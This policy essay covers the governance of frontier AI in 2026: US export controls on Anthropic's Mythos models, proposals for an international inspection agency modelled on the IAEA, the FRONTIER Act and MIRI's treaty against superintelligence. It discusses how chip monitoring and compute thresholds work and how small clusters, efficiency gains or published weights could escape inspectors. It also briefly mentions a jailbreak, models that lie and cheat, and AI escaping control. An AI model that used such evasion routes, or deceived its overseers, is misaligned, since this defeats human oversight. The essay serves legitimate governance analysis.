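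The company had an interest in playing down the finding, but some outsiders also thought the government had overreacted. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* describes an open letter whose signatories, including the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so.

### A hundred American institutions

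Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of more than 900 billion dollars, so it had little time to wait for a court. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could have access to Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), an annex to the letter named more than 100 American companies and government agencies.

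The exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but one doing the same job for a company in Paris could not. The public still had no access to Fable 5 in any country. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original order had shut out cyber defenders from allied countries, and that every organisation on the new list was American. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, wrote the next day that it was unclear which companies the government would select.

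Semafor reported that American officials were concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic could check a partner's computer security, but a company without an intelligence service is poorly placed to judge such links.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. In return, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. Although Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating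 with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American or foreign, would regain access.

### How Europe responded

European officials had no part in these decisions. On 14 June the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Commission had no leverage beyond this statement, which Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) presented as Brussels pushing back. Regnier also said that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

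The researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the shutdown was a wake-up call but disagreed about the remedy. Several wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would have helped little in June, because the company was obeying an order from its own government, and only the trade threats would have put any pressure on Washington.

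### OpenAI's two launches

On the day Lutnick released Mythos 5 to his list, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

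OpenAI itself chose who would get full access to its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the danger threshold in its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it would widen access over time through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI wrote the framework and judges when a model has crossed the threshold, so without the government selection that Altman objects to, the company still decides who gets access.

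### The case for deciding this way

Speed is the best argument for what the companies and the Commerce Department did. The department issued its order three days after Fable 5 came out and withdrew it 18 days later. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that it had needed "just two weeks" to address its concerns. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, and an international body would probably not even have met. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so a rule that took a year to write would have come after defenders had lost their head start.

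Anthropic also knew more about its model than anyone outside, and its partners knew their own code. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws as soon as the partners did. A repair to a widely used browser or operating system protects users in every country, including people without access to the model, but it does less for a water company whose control software nobody else uses.

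These are good reasons to restrict a model quickly, but they don't explain why the criteria for the list had to be secret or why allied defenders had to wait. Acting quickly also meant that the organisations defending American infrastructure lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, along with everyone else.

### What a public body would have needed

Anthropic opposed the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked about his evidence, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

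A public body would first have needed authority over model releases. Export law restricts foreigners' access, but an American criminal can also get around a model's safeguards. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. With authority over releases, the body could have restricted the risky function for everyone and kept the rest of the model available.

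A regulator would also have needed the right to test models before release and compare them with rivals. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI rely on voluntary agreements with developers. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the department's order harder to understand. The House members asked who had carried out the evaluations behind the order and whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things. In June, the main published comparison came from the company under investigation. A regulator with its own test results could have answered the members' questions.

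Test results still need a standard for judging them. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they require and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. The criteria look reasonable, but the companies drafting them sell the models they would apply to, so a public body would have to set the thresholds and decide the consequences of each score. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step under existing law. Once the department knows which technical features concern it, it could publish them as a formal control so that every developer would know what is covered.

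After Anthropic's April announcement, members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked the National Cyber Director to work with industry on expanding controlled access for trusted defenders. A public scheme would still need someone to choose the users, as well as published criteria, a way to apply, and reasons for each refusal. Anthropic has since introduced some of these elements. From October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. However, Anthropic still judges the applications, and some applicants may compete with it.

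An emergency order could still be issued as quickly as in June if it expired after a few weeks unless the regulator justified it to an independent reviewer. The developer would see the evidence and have a chance to fix the problem. Secret evidence could be shared in a classified session, as the House members offered to do for Lutnick's answers. Excluded users should also be able to appeal. In June the obvious formal route was a lawsuit, which was too slow to be of much use against a shutdown that lasted 18 days.

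None of these powers would have given a hospital in Lyon a say, because American regulators are accountable to Americans. Accascina, a former United Nations Development Programme official, objects that a single national administration now decides which populations get such technology. He wants a small UN unit to test models by agreement with the laboratories. The unit could tell excluded countries how dangerous a model was, but it could get them access only if the US government also accepted limits on its export orders.

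## An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

A United Nations testing unit like the one Accascina wants could examine only what the laboratories agreed to show it. The IAEA has more power because states that sign a safeguards agreement must let its inspectors into their nuclear sites. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want a body with a similar right to enter data centres. The agency, founded in 1957, also helps its members use nuclear technology peacefully.

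### From declaration to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, as the IAEA (2015) explains, to place all their nuclear material and activities under safeguards. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept these safeguards, and inspectors visit only the civilian sites those states offer.

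The process starts with a country's own records. According to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, a national authority measures how much nuclear material the country's plants have received, produced, shipped or lost. The country then reports to the IAEA what it holds and where.

Inspectors check the declaration by material accounting. They count and measure the fuel rods and the containers of uranium or plutonium powder, then compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. If a plant has declared 200 containers and the inspectors find 199, the operator has to explain the difference. The method works because nobody can copy nuclear material, so a kilogram that leaves one container must be somewhere else.

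Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that reveal tampering. It also uses environmental sampling, because tiny traces of uranium can expose work a state never declared (US Department of Energy, 2021). According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency has 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, with 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras, 858 staff and a budget of about 178 million euros.

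Inspectors who find a breach must report it to the director-general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. If the board agrees that the state has not complied, it must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this procedure as straightforward and automatic in theory. It adds that the board is a political body and the agency's statute does not define non-compliance, so in practice governments can argue over whether a failure counts and when to report it.

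The board can also make its finding in one vote and refer the case in another. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. The process took longer the second time. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, after considering a draft resolution, quoted by PBS, on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran kept inspectors out of them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reports that Iran restricted access to most of its 22 nuclear sites for more than a year. By September 2026 the agency had long since lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared material is.

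The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, the first referral in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions (bne IntelliNews, 2026, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*). The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, and Russia and China, which both voted against the referral (Al-Monitor, 2026), can each veto sanctions in the Security Council.

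### Counting chips instead of uranium

An AI agency could follow the same steps, with data centres in place of nuclear plants. The most detailed account is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Under this proposal, companies would notify their government before any training run above a compute threshold. Governments would also collect reports on large data centres and large cloud computing jobs. These notifications and reports would make up a country's declaration.

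Accounting for advanced chips would mean giving each one a unique identity and tracking it in a registry from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors could check a random sample of chips, because a smuggler would have to divert thousands to train a frontier model, and the checks would probably catch some of them.

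A chip could also help to prove where it is. The auditor sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply proves less, since a congested network also causes delays. (Belfield writes that a chip smuggled from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but over that distance the extra delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is easier to detect.)

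Inspectors need evidence of how owners use their chips, as well as where the chips are. A registry shows how much computing a country could do, but the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. In this respect chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself, and Belfield compares a training run to enrichment. One method is to send challenges to randomly chosen chips and see whether they have spare capacity to answer. A chip that doesn't answer may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Most chips in a commercial data centre are busy with something, so inspectors would still have to compare the results with the owner's usage reports.

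Visits to data centres would come last. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar fears about their model weights. Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, to check that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring.

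The agency would then need a board to decide what counts as a violation. Records can show whether a company declared a training run, but whether its safety tests were good enough is a matter of judgement, and a government with a leading AI company would have reasons to take that company's side. Delay would also do more damage than in the nuclear case. The IAEA's board took fifteen months to make a referral after its 2025 finding. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that, after a similar delay, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the one in dispute.

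Most designs replace the Security Council with trade penalties, above all a refusal to sell chips. Belfield also describes chips with a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed electronic certificate. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. That would work faster than any UN resolution, but whoever issued the certificates could shut down another country's data centres. European officials who objected when Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June would be unlikely to accept such chips if Washington issued the certificates. Belfield's list of possible features includes joint control by several parties, which might make the idea easier to accept.

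### OpenAI's proposal and Altman's second call

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's founders, describes an IAEA for superintelligence in a single paragraph. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies would first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries would then make those parts law.

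OpenAI's proposed authority would deal only with existential risk and would leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI gave no number for the threshold and did not explain what would happen if a major power refused to join. It suggested that the authority could back an agreement to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. It also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Advocates of a treaty against superintelligence disagree, and want a similar agency to enforce a ban.

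Altman returned to the idea on 19 February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and reports that he stressed such a body must be able to react quickly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes his warning that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He gave no more detail on the agency's powers than OpenAI had in 2023.

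By July he was calling for a forum under American leadership. Chesterman and Hall (2026) note in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that this plan did not mention the United Nations. Both are former members of a UN advisory body on AI. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reports and help governments build up their own regulators. It would not license every model. Willing countries could start without the United States and China, though Chesterman and Hall consider both indispensable in the long run. Several governments also called for an agency in 2026. Such an agency would have no power to stop anyone, which is the main reason it would be far easier to set up than the authority OpenAI proposed.

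### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole countries. Each national regulator would deal with its own country's companies, so the international body would not have to do most of the inspecting. The proposal is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization and similar bodies for shipping and money laundering. A country would not get a certificate if its rules were too lax or it failed to enforce them.

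Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse goods from uncertified countries if the supply chain involved AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could begin this way and draw in others who want to trade with them.

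Countries often fail to impose sanctions because each would rather let others bear the cost. To address this, the stronger version of the scheme in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) would require a country to write the trade bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. The bans would then apply automatically, and governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to act together. Harack says the scheme would not need a treaty.

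The import ban might prove too broad to use. As AI spreads through design, logistics and customer service, almost every product will have some AI in its supply chain, and customs officers can't see it. If the ban were applied strictly to the United States or China, it would become a general trade embargo. The ban on selling chips is much narrower and easier to enforce.

The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect such systems to need separate rules, and arms control is slow, so starting with civilian AI makes sense. But a state could use the exemption to escape the standards by bringing its most advanced laboratory under military control.

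### Belfield's four linked institutions

Belfield keeps closer to the nuclear model and links four institutions. At the national level, companies would at first only notify the government of large training runs. As risks grew, they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. They would also have to protect their model weights better. In 2024 no company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs from stealing the weights. Regulators could also hold back a risky model until it passed independent tests.

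An International AI Agency would align these national systems and check that members applied them. It would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Belfield wanted the agency to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. He expected this to take a long time, since the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

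The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency leverage. Under the NPT, members may not export nuclear material or equipment to states that fall short of the IAEA's safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that broke the agency's rules. The companies that make these chips and the equipment used to produce them are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to agree. Stockpiling would not help a state denied chips for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would carry out the largest training runs itself.

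| | OpenAI | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | National rules on civilian AI | Large training runs and the most advanced chips |
| Who controls it? | An international authority | A certifying body, with members enforcing through trade | National regulators, an international agency and chip-exporting states |
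| Who gets access? | Left open, but smaller developers stay free of the rules | Certified countries trade with one another | Compliant countries can buy chips and share in the benefits |
| How is compliance checked? | Inspections, audits, and tracking of compute and energy | Review of each country's laws and enforcement | Chip registry, remote checks and, later, inspections |
| What if a major power stays out? | No answer | Members refuse its AI goods and may refuse to sell it chips | Members refuse to sell it advanced chips |

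Belfield doubts that China would join, because the United States worries about Chinese spying and China resents American restrictions on chip exports. He therefore expects an agency of American allies. He thinks the chip agreement would still be better for China than the existing controls, which cut off its supply, because China could buy chips once it showed that it followed the rules. He concedes that the scheme could look as unfair as the NPT, with one group of states deciding who else may have a technology that the group already possesses.

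Refusing to sell chips is also a limited penalty. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies published most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. They might have done better with free access to chips, and the controls may matter more as training runs grow. But so far, China has stayed no more than months behind.

### The FRONTIER Act as a national layer

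When Belfield wrote, an American executive order already required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a larger system into law. The bill would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

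Duties increase with the size of the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the two higher tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | any | any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
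| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, pass an annual outside audit |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to assess risks |

Under the bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license independent verifiers rather than the models themselves, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight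 or escaping control.

The Secretary could then suspend the model. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and specify what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June included none of these provisions. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official might still try to use export law on other grounds.

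The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $10 million a day, but a large developer that failed to register would pay only $10,000 a day. That is less than $4 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

Such a law would give an international agency only part of what it needs. The verifiers would produce the safety assessments, but the bill sets up no chip registry and gives foreign inspectors no access. It also doesn't require approval before a training run starts or a model is released, which Belfield eventually wants from national regulators. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* said in mid-September that Congress was unlikely to do anything substantive before the midterm elections.

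### How a fixed threshold ages

The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to a large, visible cluster of chips. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in that time:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

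Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same model takes a ninth of the computing two years later, and if it improves sixfold, a thirty-sixth. The table below illustrates what this means for an inspector, using round figures of $30,000 and 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for each chip.

| Same capability | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Cost of chips |
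|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $960 million |
| Two years later, threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts | $107 million |
| Two years later, sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts | $27 million |

The first cluster would be hard to hide because it needs its own large building and a contract with a power company. The 900 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and a developer willing to wait a year could manage with about 220. Neither growth rate is certain, but the slower one is not extreme compared with the tenfold fall in cost every two years that Ho and colleagues cited, though part of that fall comes from cheaper chips.

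A fixed threshold would still cover the companies at the frontier, because they use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to save on chips. But it would miss companies that, two years later, match the capability of a model that was dangerous enough to regulate when it first appeared. To keep covering that capability, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the slower case, and inspectors would have to monitor many more data centres.

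Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on LessWrong, notes that the bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill also tells the under secretary to set the threshold where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, the under secretary would have to conclude that the threshold was too high but could not lower it.

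Whether this is a mistake depends on what the threshold is for. A rising threshold makes sense if the aim is to find new dangers in the most advanced models, because nobody has yet seen what they can do. The threshold needs to fall if the aim is to keep a known ability, such as help with a biological weapon, from becoming widely available. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that even GPT-5 used less than 10²⁶ operations.

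Regulators could instead set the threshold by capability, as OpenAI's proposal allows, but they often can't measure a capability until training is over. Belfield combines the two, requiring advance notice only for the largest training runs but tests before release for smaller models too. Testing before release works for companies that want to sell their models openly, but someone training a dangerous model in secret would not submit it. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge clusters unnecessary.

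### Nothing left to count

Publishing a model's weights creates a harder problem for inspectors than efficient training does. Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's inventory still matches the declaration. After thousands of downloads, inspectors have no total to check. Fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its safeguards would also fall below almost any compute threshold.

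An agency would have to act before the developer released the model's weights. The authority OpenAI proposes could restrict deployment, and the national regulators in Belfield's proposal could refuse to authorise a release. The FRONTIER Act is milder. It gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and a public report, but the developer could then go ahead unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer outside the regime published the weights, members would have no legal power over it. Inspectors could still watch for large data centres running the model, because serving millions of people takes many chips, but a small group of attackers would need fewer.

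### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Within weeks of OpenAI's proposal, security researchers Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the whole comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argue that fear of nuclear war made the IAEA possible. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do, whereas in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They also argue that nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that spreads easily, especially when developers publish it.

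Belfield replies that although the software may be intangible, training a frontier model takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. There are also fewer suppliers than in the nuclear industry. International controls on nuclear exports cover types of equipment that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also argues that testing new models is the way to get the evidence that is lacking.

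Belfield's reply about evidence has become stronger since then. Models that find and exploit software flaws better than most experts have given governments a concrete danger to discuss, though not proof of a threat to human survival. His reply about materials holds for the largest training runs but gets weaker as efficiency improves. It doesn't answer the point about published models, on which Afina and Lewis seem right to me.

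Afina and Lewis would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises products as they reach the market, together with an international body for research and standards. This overlaps with Belfield's proposal, in which national regulators would also test models before release. The two proposals differ mainly over whether anyone should control training. Afina and Lewis still call the IAEA's own safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

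### Iran, Syria and Russia

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, accepts that inspections can work and asks what happens after they find something. He begins with Iran, where whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions led Iran to negotiate. The resulting agreement took effect in 2016 and lifted sanctions in return for extensive access for inspectors. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

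His other two cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors into a member state at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the organisation's governing council, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

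Wasil still thinks such agencies are worth having. Inspectors give governments facts they can trust, even when they then disagree about what to do. An AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely, which he suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

That is a long time for an agreement that relies on counting chips. If efficiency improved threefold every year for a decade, a single chip could complete the 32,000-chip run in about 50 days. That pace may well not last. Members could agree to restrict work on more efficient methods, but that would require monitoring research as well as equipment.

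Supporters of a chip agreement can also reply to Wasil that exporters don't need the Security Council's approval to refuse a sale. Russia could not have vetoed a decision by Taiwan and the Netherlands. But the arrangement also protects the exporters, since it would be hard to use against the United States, which designs most of the chips and trains many of the most advanced models.

The nuclear precedent helps least with the countries that lead in the technology. The IAEA's record comes mainly from states without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers submit to little inspection. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because the frontier models are there. Wasil's cases suggest that rules are hard to enforce against a major power or its friends, and neither Iran nor Syria was a leader in the technology concerned.

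Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* draws a similar lesson from the bombing of Iran. He thinks an AI agency would need access to the chip supply chain and the largest data centres, and enough credibility for all sides to accept its findings. The IAEA largely had access and credibility in Iran, and almost nobody doubted its main conclusions, yet Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to establish by inspection than how much uranium it has enriched.

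Brundage expects the same difficulty with AI. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but not the largest thousand, and it might never notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research. It might also have little time to respond. The 2016 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats could act if it began to build one, but some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes.

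He nevertheless supports the idea. Almost every government wants to prevent AI from escaping control or helping terrorists make biological weapons, and inspections could assure each of them that the others were taking basic precautions. He also thinks that AI supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because they depend on TSMC and ASML, which have no equivalents. He suggests using AI auditors, which could keep up with the systems they examined, to catch details that human inspectors would miss. The agency would have to find auditors that the US and China both trusted, and the most capable ones would probably come from the companies under inspection.

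## A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants inspectors to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted them to supervise companies as they continued building towards it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

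Scher and colleagues argue that because training sets a model's weights automatically, no engineer writes its goals or can edit them afterwards. They say developers still can't reliably stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. They think a system built this way and far more capable than people would plausibly wipe them out, either to remove a threat or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Even a 10 per cent chance of this, they argue, would justify stopping. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had succeeded for several years in making AI systems pursue the aims people intend (the alignment problem), and once controls on misuse were strong.

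The version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July keeps the same limits.

### Training runs and chips

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10²³ FLOP. This limit is lower because many existing models were already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people have copies of them. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or approval.

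A government would have to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could examine the model during training and pause the run. A university in Nairobi training a translation model with this much compute would therefore need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector, unless officials had exempted that kind of work.

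These limits are far below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the drafters set the ban below that to leave a margin for better algorithms. On the estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times the limit and GPT-5 about 66 times. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times the treaty's limit, and crossing it would only trigger reporting duties.

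To enforce the limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters and move them to declared sites, though owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

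The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so the time to reach the reporting threshold is:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the reporting rule in just over a week, but training a prohibited model would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

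Such small clusters would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate, and probably one with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would be rewarded with asylum under the draft.

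Inspectors would have to tell training from inference inside the declared sites. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so linking them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to check whether the owner had described it honestly. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verification would be hard, particularly distinguishing benign AI from dangerous AI.

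### Two designs for the enforcer

The best-known name for the enforcing body, the International Superintelligence Agency, comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft shares much of its wording with the MIRI paper, and its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. The enforcing bodies in both texts could approve and pause training runs, inspect sites, track chips, classify research and tighten the limits in an emergency, but they would answer to different governments.

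| | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition in the MIRI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A conference that sets policy and the budget, one vote per country | Consulted at reviews, no vote |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority, with no veto | By consensus, and each member can veto staff decisions |
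| Technical staff | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body |
| Emergency change to a limit | Director-general acts for 30 days, then a majority must agree | Director-general acts for 30 days, then both powers must agree |
| Short-notice inspection | Needs a majority of the council | Needs both powers |
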